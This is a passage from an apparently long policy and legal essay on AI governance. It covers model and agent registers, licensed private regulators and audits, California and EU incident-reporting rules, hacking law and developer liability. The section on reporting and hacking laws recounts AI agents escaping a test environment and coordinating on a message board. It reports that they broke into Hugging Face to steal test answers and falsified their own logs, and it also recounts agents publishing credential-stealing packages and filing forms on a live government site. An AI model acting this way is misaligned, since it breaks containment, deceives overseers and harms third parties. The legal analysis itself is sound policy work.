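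Her first proposal, which she made with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, is a national register of frontier models. Before deploying a model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government:

- how much computing power and data it used, and how many parameters the model has
- what the training data was and where it came from
- which tests it ran on the model's behavior and safety
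- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks

The model wouldn't have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential, as it does with tax returns, and could penalize a developer for leaving things out or lying.

Buyers would do much of the enforcement. A business that bought access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, or pay a penalty itself, just as an employer has to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. If a foreign developer had no American assets, the government could penalize its American customers instead. If officials suspended a model's registration, its commercial customers would have to stop using it. Hadfield suggests that software could check the registration each time a customer's program calls the model.

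The register would miss some of the models that worry people most. Developers would have to register a model only when they want to deploy it, so the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face might never have appeared on the register. A model used only internally also has no buyer to check that it is registered. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check that the model is registered.

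Her second proposal is a register of autonomous agents, AI systems that can plan and act on a general instruction. A user might give an agent $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million selling goods online. The agent could then hire people, sign supply contracts and set prices for months with little supervision. A supplier that doesn't get paid may not know whom to sue, because it may have no way to trace the agent to its user. California lost its contempt case against Rocklite because investigators gave the papers to the wrong employees, and with an unregistered agent, nobody may know who should get them.

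Hadfield would require each agent to have a public, lasting identification. Legislators could link it to a person or company responsible for what the agent does, and decide whether the user or the developer is liable. They might eventually let agents own property and be sued directly, as companies are, but the agents would then need assets or insurance.

Registration suits agents that trade, because the other party can refuse to deal with an unregistered one. It helps much less against an agent that breaks into a computer, because the victim never chose to deal with it.

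### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield's third proposal, developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is to license private regulators. She thinks officials know too little about AI to specify tests, so they leave the details to companies and industry-led standards bodies. Private companies then end up deciding how much risk the public should bear.

In her system, the government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. Several private regulators would compete to turn that outcome into tests and procedures, and each developer would have to hire one and meet its requirements. If a regulator's methods didn't achieve the outcome, the government could suspend or revoke its license.

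American brokerages already work under a similar system. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve those rules. FINRA has no competitors, however. Hadfield wants several private regulators so that the government can credibly threaten to close one, and so that investors have a reason to pay for better ways of testing AI.

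This works only if the government can observe the outcome. It can count crashes by self-driving cars and revoke the license of a regulator whose clients' cars crash too often. But a biological attack may never happen, so a careless regulator and a careful one could have the same clean record for years. Officials would then have to judge the regulators' tests directly, which requires the technical knowledge that Hadfield thinks they lack.

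### Independent auditing

Auditing requires less new institution-building than private regulation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with secure access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal models, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions. They could therefore examine experimental models that Hadfield's register would not cover. Weil, who advocates liability, is one of the paper's many contributors, so an advocate of liability can also see a use for audits.

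The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors get more inside information and examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models. The paper recommends monitoring systems continuously and letting findings expire when their assumptions stop being true.

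California's two audit laws, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, regulate auditors but don't require developers to use them. Under the first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The act expressly does not require any developer to hire one, and its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework.

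The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the agency can remove those who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general. AB 1405 doesn't require developers to be audited either.

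An early version of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. This is better for victims, but it makes an audit less valuable to a developer, especially since a critical audit could help the plaintiff.

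Newsom went further nine days later. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI and to AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. Moses reports that the order told agencies to speed up the audit laws and make recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutoffs. Kuang notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Hadfield is one of four experts advising on the recommendations, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). On November 18 the state released what the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight".

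### Disclosure on the developer's terms

SB 53 makes developers follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, so a careful company with detailed commitments risks penalties that a vaguer competitor avoids. This gives the careful company a reason to promise less. Companies also influenced the law's disclosure requirements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

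Ziosi and colleagues answer that SB 53 shouldn't be the final law, and that its disclosures will help legislators write better ones. California passed the audit laws within a year of SB 53 and is now considering compulsory verification. But in his order, Newsom attributes the urgency to public revelations about dangerous incidents. In the state's view, the best-known of these, the Hugging Face intrusion, fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so it is hard to tell how much the law's disclosures contributed to the later measures.

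A better reply is that a published promise gives an auditor something to check. Without that promise, the auditor would need a standard for safe AI development, and nobody has yet written a satisfactory one.

### Slow to build and open to capture

New institutions take time to create. Hadfield and her co-authors proposed their register in July 2023, and the United States still doesn't have one. California's register of auditors may not open until 2029. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Legislators dropped a proposed state AI safety commission from SB 813. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a September 2026 bill in Congress would go much further by creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

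Governors can shorten some of these delays. According to Moses, California's criteria for verification organizations are due May 1, 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. Hadfield's model register could also start small, because it would mostly collect information that well-run developers already have.

Capture is harder to prevent because few people understand frontier AI well, and they move between developers, research groups and government. Since working on the Carnegie report, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, another of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest how often officials will depend on the industry's past or future employees, though they don't show that anyone's judgment was biased. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well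 as safety experts. It also lets companies pay their own auditors, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 once included a 12-month ban on auditors taking jobs with companies they had audited, but legislators removed it.

Hadfield replies that public regulators face the same pressures. Politicians need campaign money, officials may hope for jobs in the industry, and agencies lack expertise. A private regulator that is too lenient can lose its license and all its customers at once. She concludes that private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and may be less likely. Her argument is more convincing for the many companies that use AI to screen job applicants than for the five labs in Becker's bill. Five customers can't support many competing regulators, and if one regulator served three of them, the government would hesitate to close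 it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards that could work even in a small market. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would keep developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving from a developer to an auditor, or from an auditor to a developer. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This nonprofit is modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

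### The older law behind statutes and registers

Safety statutes rely on older law mainly to check whether disclosures are true and to punish false ones. This requires subpoena powers, protection for employees who report violations, and workable court procedure. Trade secret and public records law must let officials read confidential material without having to publish it. State statutes must also survive constitutional challenges.

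Hadfield's registers depend on company law, because a model's or agent's entry helps only if it leads to somebody with an address and assets. The power to suspend a model also depends on administrative law, the rules for challenging government decisions. If a court put a suspension on hold for a year while it heard the developer's appeal, the model would stay in use for that year.

AI auditing rules draw on the regulation of existing professions. AB 1405, for instance, leaves California's accountancy board to investigate accountants who break its rules. As long as audits are voluntary, they also depend on liability law, because a favorable audit is worth more to a developer, and perhaps to its insurer, if there is a real chance that a court will make the developer pay for harm.

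## Do reporting and hacking laws catch an AI system that breaks out?

In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, running them as agents in a closed test environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving notes for one another, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs. No human directed them to attack Hugging Face.

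Officials learned about the breach because two companies chose to disclose it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contacted law enforcement before OpenAI had identified its models as the intruders, according to the legal news site Above the Law. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 and OpenAI confirmed its role some days later. OpenAI also told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

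Victims don't always notice a break-in. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which hadn't noticed. Officials will usually learn about break-ins that victims miss only if the developer reports them, so it matters a good deal which incidents the law requires developers to report.

### California's four kinds of incident

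SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. Four kinds of event qualify, but each must also meet a further condition.

| Event | Further condition | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
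| A catastrophic risk becomes real | The harm reaches the act's scale: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm near that scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | Agents escaped, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The behavior shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it | Agents falsified logs, but the increase in risk is open to argument |

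Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". He is plainly correct about the first three kinds of incident, but the fourth is a closer question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that try to elicit deception may not apply. Agents that coordinate in secret, falsify their logs and attack a real company are also some evidence that a more capable model could do something much worse.

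But SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material", or what to compare it with. The developer makes the first judgment, and LawAI thinks no developer can make it with confidence. A company that would rather not report can therefore give a plausible reason for not doing so.

The injury condition has stranger results when a model is stolen. LawAI points out that if a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would often have no duty to tell California until the theft led to an injury. By then, the thieves might have been using the model for a year. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the act isn't meant to force AI companies to report every computer security breach. That is a sensible reason to leave out a stolen customer list, but a weaker one for leaving out stolen weights and escaped agents, which are among the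 main dangers that a developer's safety framework has to address.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required reports of a model acting autonomously even if no one was injured, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could also have disputed that the breach met this condition, but the bill would have required annual outside audits, which might have found the problem sooner.

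California might have heard in one other way under SB 53, which requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI was using these models internally, so a thorough assessment might have mentioned their behavior. However, the act doesn't require any particular assessment, so a developer that does fewer or narrower ones has less to report. An explainer published alongside the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* urges technical staff to press their employers to promise frequent, detailed assessments in their safety frameworks, because SB 53 makes those promises binding.

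### Computing power as a poor measure of danger

All four kinds of incident must involve a frontier model, which SB 53 defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI says it didn't intend to release. LawAI notes that public information doesn't show whether its training passed the threshold. If it didn't, SB 53 would not require a report of anything that model did alone, even if it killed someone. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part, so the breach could still involve a frontier model if Sol's training was large enough.

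The threshold measures the computing power used to train a model, but the amount needed to reach a given level of ability keeps changing. Suppose that developers halve it each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as good at breaking into servers but would use only half the computing power set by the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's abilities using much less computing power.

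The threshold also doesn't count the computing power used to run a model after training. One agent looking for a way out of a test is a smaller problem than 1,200 agents sharing what they find, but the training total is the same in both cases if the agents are all copies of one model.

The compute threshold is practical because a company can work out before training whether the law will apply, and small firms can tell without a lawyer that it won't. LawAI's proposal to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models would resolve the doubt about OpenAI's internal model, because OpenAI would qualify as a frontier developer through its largest model. The proposal wouldn't cover a company that trains all its models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and more companies will be able to build capable models below that threshold as training becomes more efficient.

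The EU AI Act handles this somewhat better. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which subjects it to stricter rules. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it, but the Commission has to know about the model first, which is hard if the developer has never released it.

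### A European definition written for products

Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

1. "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health"
2. for critical infrastructure, "a serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation
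3. a breach of duties under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights"
4. "serious harm to property or the environment"

This is much broader than California's definition in one respect, since a single death is enough and the act sets no $1 billion threshold. But legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use, such as controlling a machine or screening job applicants. They added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and reused the existing definition. A faulty machine tends to injure somebody or break something, but an agent that breaks into a server copies or alters data, which the definition doesn't list.

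LawAI checks the Hugging Face breach against the AI Act's list of reportable harms. Nobody died, EU law doesn't treat Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and the public record shows no sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which in the Act seems to mean physical objects. OpenAI would therefore have had a clearer duty to report if the agents had burned out a rack of servers than it had when they broke into the company's systems.

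The Commission noticed the problem before the breach. Its guidelines treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The examples include cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. In self-exfiltration, the model itself carries out the breach, so LawAI argues that the guidelines also cover a model that attacks another company. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI has signed, supports this reading. It calls for providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches that their model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

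Neither document binds a court. The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the act, and no other body enforces this chapter, so most providers will probably follow them. A provider facing a fine could still argue that a regulator can't add an item to a list that legislators wrote. The Commission would reply that EU courts interpret a law by its purpose as well as its wording, and that this duty exists so that officials learn about dangerous models. That is a good argument, but changing the definition would be safer, because courts are often reluctant to punish a company under a stretched one. A court that accepted the Commission's reading would also have to decide which breaches are "serious". LawAI would look at the number of agents, their escape from isolation and their falsified logs.

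OpenAI's report to the AI Office doesn't show that the company accepts the broad reading. In May 2026 its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. OpenAI didn't report that incident to the AI Office. In June its agents broke into an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported that incident.

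OpenAI may have judged the RubyGems incident less serious than the Hugging Face breach, relied on the narrow definition, or concluded that the incident fell outside the act, which covers only models on the EU market. Outsiders can't tell which. The Hugging Face breach was also easier to report, since the victim had already detected and announced it.

### Why the hacking law doesn't fit

A person who broke into Hugging Face to steal test answers would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law whose gradual expansion Dickinson criticizes. An AI agent can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to charge OpenAI or its staff. The act's main offenses depend on what the defendant intended.

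One provision makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Another covers someone who knowingly sends out code and intentionally causes damage with it. Both require intent, so neither fits an event that nobody planned. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Another provision requires only recklessness, which means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think it could apply because OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards, assigned the models to exploit software flaws, and left one indirect link to the outside world.

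Under this provision, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the defendant must still have "intentionally" accessed the computer without authorization. A developer who carelessly lets an AI system escape may be reckless about the damage it does, but hasn't intentionally accessed the computers it breaks into. A companion provision doesn't require recklessness, but it still requires intentional access. It is also uncertain whether there would be any damage, because the act defines damage as impairing data or a computer system, and copying the answers to a test may not impair either.

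Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and caused far more disruption than he had planned. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia let a claim against Porsche proceed after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update, and only the damage was unintended. OpenAI set up a test and did not expect the access, so the two cases help a prosecutor less than they seem to.

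Liability under hacking laws may also depend on whether the AI system or its user accessed the computer. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the first court to consider the case thought this access could be unauthorized even though the customers had agreed to it, because Amazon had expressly refused permission. A later decision favored Perplexity. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the court held that the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website.

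A prosecutor could try to apply that reasoning to OpenAI, which was the user of its own agents during the test, but this would be a stretch. Comet's customers had asked it to go to Amazon, and Ropes & Gray thinks the result may depend on technical details, such as whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the website. Even if a court decided that the access was OpenAI's, the prosecutor would still have to prove that it was intentional. Federal courts normally determine a company's intent from what its employees intended, and an AI agent isn't an employee.

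Alston & Bird divides the cases by what the user asked for. Someone who tells an agent to hack a company is guilty in the ordinary way. Someone who gives a vague instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking may be guilty if the break-in was foreseeable enough. If an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have expected, intent is very hard to prove. The Hugging Face breach falls between the vague instruction and the unforeseeable act, because OpenAI asked its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

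Earlier warnings could change the answer. Courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it, a doctrine called willful blindness. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If its staff understood then that agents were getting into outside systems, and kept using weak containment, it would be harder to call the later break-in a surprise. A prosecutor would probably still need to show that staff were practically certain the agents would do it again. Knowing only that they might is recklessness, which isn't enough for the access element of the offense.

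In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, including AI agents, but the order can't change what they have to prove. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the current law anyway, and wants Congress to extend it to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorized access through AI agents. The current law falls short because recklessness about the access itself isn't enough for liability, and the amendment would change that.

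It could also discourage some useful testing. Developers need to test whether a model can hack before they release it, and the EU AI Act requires adversarial tests of the most capable models. A court would therefore need to distinguish a careful test that went wrong from a careless one. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards, what risks they considered and what containment they relied on. An investigator would ask for these records first, and a careful developer could use them to defend against a charge of recklessness.

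### Who could investigate

Suppose OpenAI had reported the breach under SB 53. Developers file through a secure portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and members of the public can report incidents too, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. The developer has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but doesn't have to hand over logs. According to LawAI, nothing in SB 53 lets Cal OES require a follow-up report or a technical investigation. OpenAI could therefore decline to answer any questions from the office.

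Cal OES couldn't have done much with the report, either, because SB 53 lets it share incident reports with the governor, legislators, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers. Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models, and found them, because OpenAI had spoken publicly. A confidential report to Cal OES wouldn't have prompted that search.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has much stronger powers, which don't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. He can subpoena records, but he needs a reason to do so. He announced an investigation only after somebody else had revealed the breach. Members of Congress, who also acted after the breach was revealed, have demanded key records from the company, with little success.

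The hacking law may help investigators more than it helps prosecutors. A federal grand jury can demand documents on suspicion that someone committed a crime, well before anyone can prove intent. But grand jury evidence is generally secret, so officials who write or enforce safety rules might learn little from it.

The fullest outside account of the breach came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups to which OpenAI voluntarily gave access. Their report, published in late August, covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's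 failures as an organization.

A court would need to know about those failures. What staff knew in May is relevant to recklessness, and how the safeguards performed is relevant to whether OpenAI followed its published safety framework. OpenAI had good reasons to let outsiders see its records, and the researchers could have refused its terms. But a company that may be sued usually won't volunteer evidence that would help the other side.

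### Proposals to widen the reporting duty

On September 18, in Executive Order N-9-26, the Governor of California asked state agencies to recommend a new definition of "critical safety incident." Under the order, the definition should cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents," including those that large developers had recently reported. The recommendations that the Governor released on November 18 include expanded incident reporting. They would also require companies to develop independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

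These changes need legislation. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom, whose term ends in January 2027, planned another order to let agencies prepare for new AI safety laws before legislators pass them. Such an order could save months of preparation, but it can't create a duty to report. Since the breach, OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for a stronger SB 53.

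LawAI has published the most detailed proposal. A developer would have to report each of the following whether or not any harm resulted:

- unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, or changing or copying them
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

The Hugging Face breach would meet two of LawAI's four proposed triggers for reporting. A company can observe all four, so its lawyers wouldn't have to decide what counts as a material increase in catastrophic risk. LawAI would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by not monitoring its agents, just as it can now shorten its internal-use summaries by assessing less.

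Cal OES would gain the power to demand records and testimony, tell a developer to investigate particular questions, inspect the systems involved with the help of outside experts, and publish what it found. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years. The office could also send confidential warnings to other companies with the same weakness, which it could not have done for Anthropic.

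LawAI thinks the AI Office could clear up much of the uncertainty in Europe by amending its guidelines. The guidelines could confirm that a serious incident includes an attack by a model and clarify whether a near miss counts, though they wouldn't bind a court. LawAI also suggests rewarding companies that report, such as by treating a provider that discloses all its incidents as acting in good faith. Aviation rules go further and protect some people from punishment if they report. A similar rule for AI would bring in more reports, but if it were too generous, a developer could escape the consequences of a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

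The federal government has responded to AI incidents through announcements. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website after a practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. It later assigned Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design the disclosure process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary recommended practices for handling incidents during training.

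A task force's demand isn't a statute, so a developer that ignores it breaks no reporting law. California's act could make the demand more important. The act lets Cal OES accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules if its standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. Michael's process could therefore become the one developers use. If that process sent reports only to Washington, California might stop receiving them directly, since a federal standard can qualify without requiring any report to the state.

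### Whether officials could read it all

The main practical objection to a broad reporting duty is that officials would receive more reports than they could use. The Institute for Law & AI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. An office that received 20,000 reports a year would have to read about 55 every day. Companies might also report trivial events to protect themselves, and a serious report could go unread among them.

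This objection applies most strongly to LawAI's second category, a model getting around its developer's controls. The category covers 700 agents attacking another company but, read literally, it also covers one agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone and does nothing with it. Cases in between, such as the visa applications, are hard to judge. The model acted on a real government website without permission, but the department said that its systems were never compromised and that it processed none of the forms.

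A reporting law can prioritize serious incidents and still collect reports of minor ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers thresholds for compulsory reporting, voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, while airlines must report accidents to the authorities. An AI developer might have a day or two to report stolen weights or a break-in at another organization, and send everything else in a monthly file that officials could search for patterns. Ziosi and colleagues include how to sort incident reports among the choices California has to make early, because later practice will build on it.

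Cal OES would need to hire people who understand the reports well enough to sort them. For now, its problem is too few reports. Its first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but under the office's own reading of SB 53, the Hugging Face breach doesn't belong in it.

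## Can people harmed by a model make its developer pay?

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to compensate people its model harms, so victims have to sue under older law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, OpenAI faced five new complaints from private plaintiffs as well as lawsuits from eight state attorneys general. In the main American rulings on chatbots so far, trial judges were deciding whether a case could continue, and a claim that survives that stage can still lose.

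### What the claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. In a product liability case, she must show that the product was defective instead of showing that the developer was careless. She must still prove that the defect caused her loss and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

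A developer's duty of care is easiest to establish when its own conduct creates the danger. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the developer's containment. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The duty is harder to establish when a user does the harm, because courts then ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers even when the misuse was foreseeable.

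American law recognizes three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item, such as a crack in a bottle. This category fits AI badly because every copy of a model is the same. A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger. A design defect makes every copy unsafe, and most of the chatbot cases depend on this kind.

To prove a design defect, a claimant usually has to point to a safer design. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) warns that this may be difficult with a language model, since no programmer chose the harmful words. It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who admits that developers don't know precisely why a model produces one word rather than another. But a claimant can sometimes avoid having to explain the model by pointing to a missing safeguard, such as an age check or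 a rule that ends dangerous conversations.

California law also makes the victim's task easier. Under a 1978 decision of the state's Supreme Court, *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if it caused the injury and the maker can't prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. The second test makes the maker justify the design, which it knows far more about than the victim does.

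Causation may be the hardest thing for injured users to prove. Suppose a developer leaves out a safeguard that would have stopped 40% of a certain kind of harmful conversation, and 100 users are hurt by such conversations. The safeguard would have spared about 40 of them, but nobody can tell which 40. Each user has to show that the omission more likely than not caused her own injury. None can show this at 40%, so the developer pays nothing, but all 100 might win if the safeguard would have stopped 60%. This problem is common with language models because their output varies from one run to the next, and a safer version might have produced the same words.

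Chat logs are useful evidence because they record exactly what the model wrote. Victims without them have much less evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to steal someone's bank login, where the victim never learns that AI was involved.

Courts readily compensate people for physical injury and property damage but are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses couldn't recover the income they lost when their customers left. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems and alters files, the company could argue that the files are damaged property and that it should recover what it spent investigating. If the agent only copied data, the cost of the investigation looks more like a purely financial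 loss. The federal hacking law lets some victims sue for the cost of responding to a break-in, but it expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software.

### Using a safety rule to prove carelessness

A statute can help a claimant even if it doesn't mention compensation. California courts presume that a company was careless if it broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group the law protects. The company can answer that it did what a careful business trying to obey the law would have done.

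Suppose a developer's framework under SB 53 promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, but the developer skips the test and a terrorist uses the model in an attack that kills 60 people. The families would have a good argument that the breach of SB 53 shows negligence, though they would still have to prove that the test would have changed what the developer released. A mother whose son died after talking to a chatbot could not easily use SB 53 to show negligence, because the frameworks it requires are aimed at catastrophes. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, fits her case better. Since January 2026 it has required operators to keep a protocol for conversations about suicide, and it lets injured people sue, but she would first have to show that the chatbot counts as a companion chatbot.

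In either case, a published framework can be used as evidence that the company knew about a danger and thought a particular precaution was practical. A company's own promise doesn't normally set the legal standard, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts give considerable weight to industry practice. If four of five leading developers publish a commitment to run some test, the fifth will have trouble explaining why it didn't. SB 53 therefore gives claimants a public record of industry practice that they would otherwise have to obtain through litigation.

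Obeying the rules doesn't usually protect a developer completely from liability. Unless a legislature decides otherwise, courts treat compliance as necessary for reasonable care but not as proof of it. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant also can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although it can still contest causation and foreseeability.

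### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling came in the case that Megan Garcia brought after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims against Character Technologies and Google go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not decide whether either company had done anything wrong.

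Character Technologies argued that product liability didn't cover its app because the app was a service. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained, for example, that the app didn't check users' ages or give them a proper way to report problems.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, since nobody can describe what is wrong with a chatbot app without describing what the chatbot says. He would limit product liability to physical goods. He also argues that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check that the Constitution would not let the government require. The Supreme Court weakened that last argument a month after the Character AI ruling, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic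 websites.

Goldman's main objection is stronger for some claims than for others. A missing age check is part of the app's design, regardless of what the chatbot says. But many plaintiffs complain that a chatbot agreed with everything they told it. That tendency is a design choice, because a developer can train it into or out of a model, but it appears only in the chatbot's words. Conway's test doesn't settle whether such a complaint is about the app's design or the chatbot's words.

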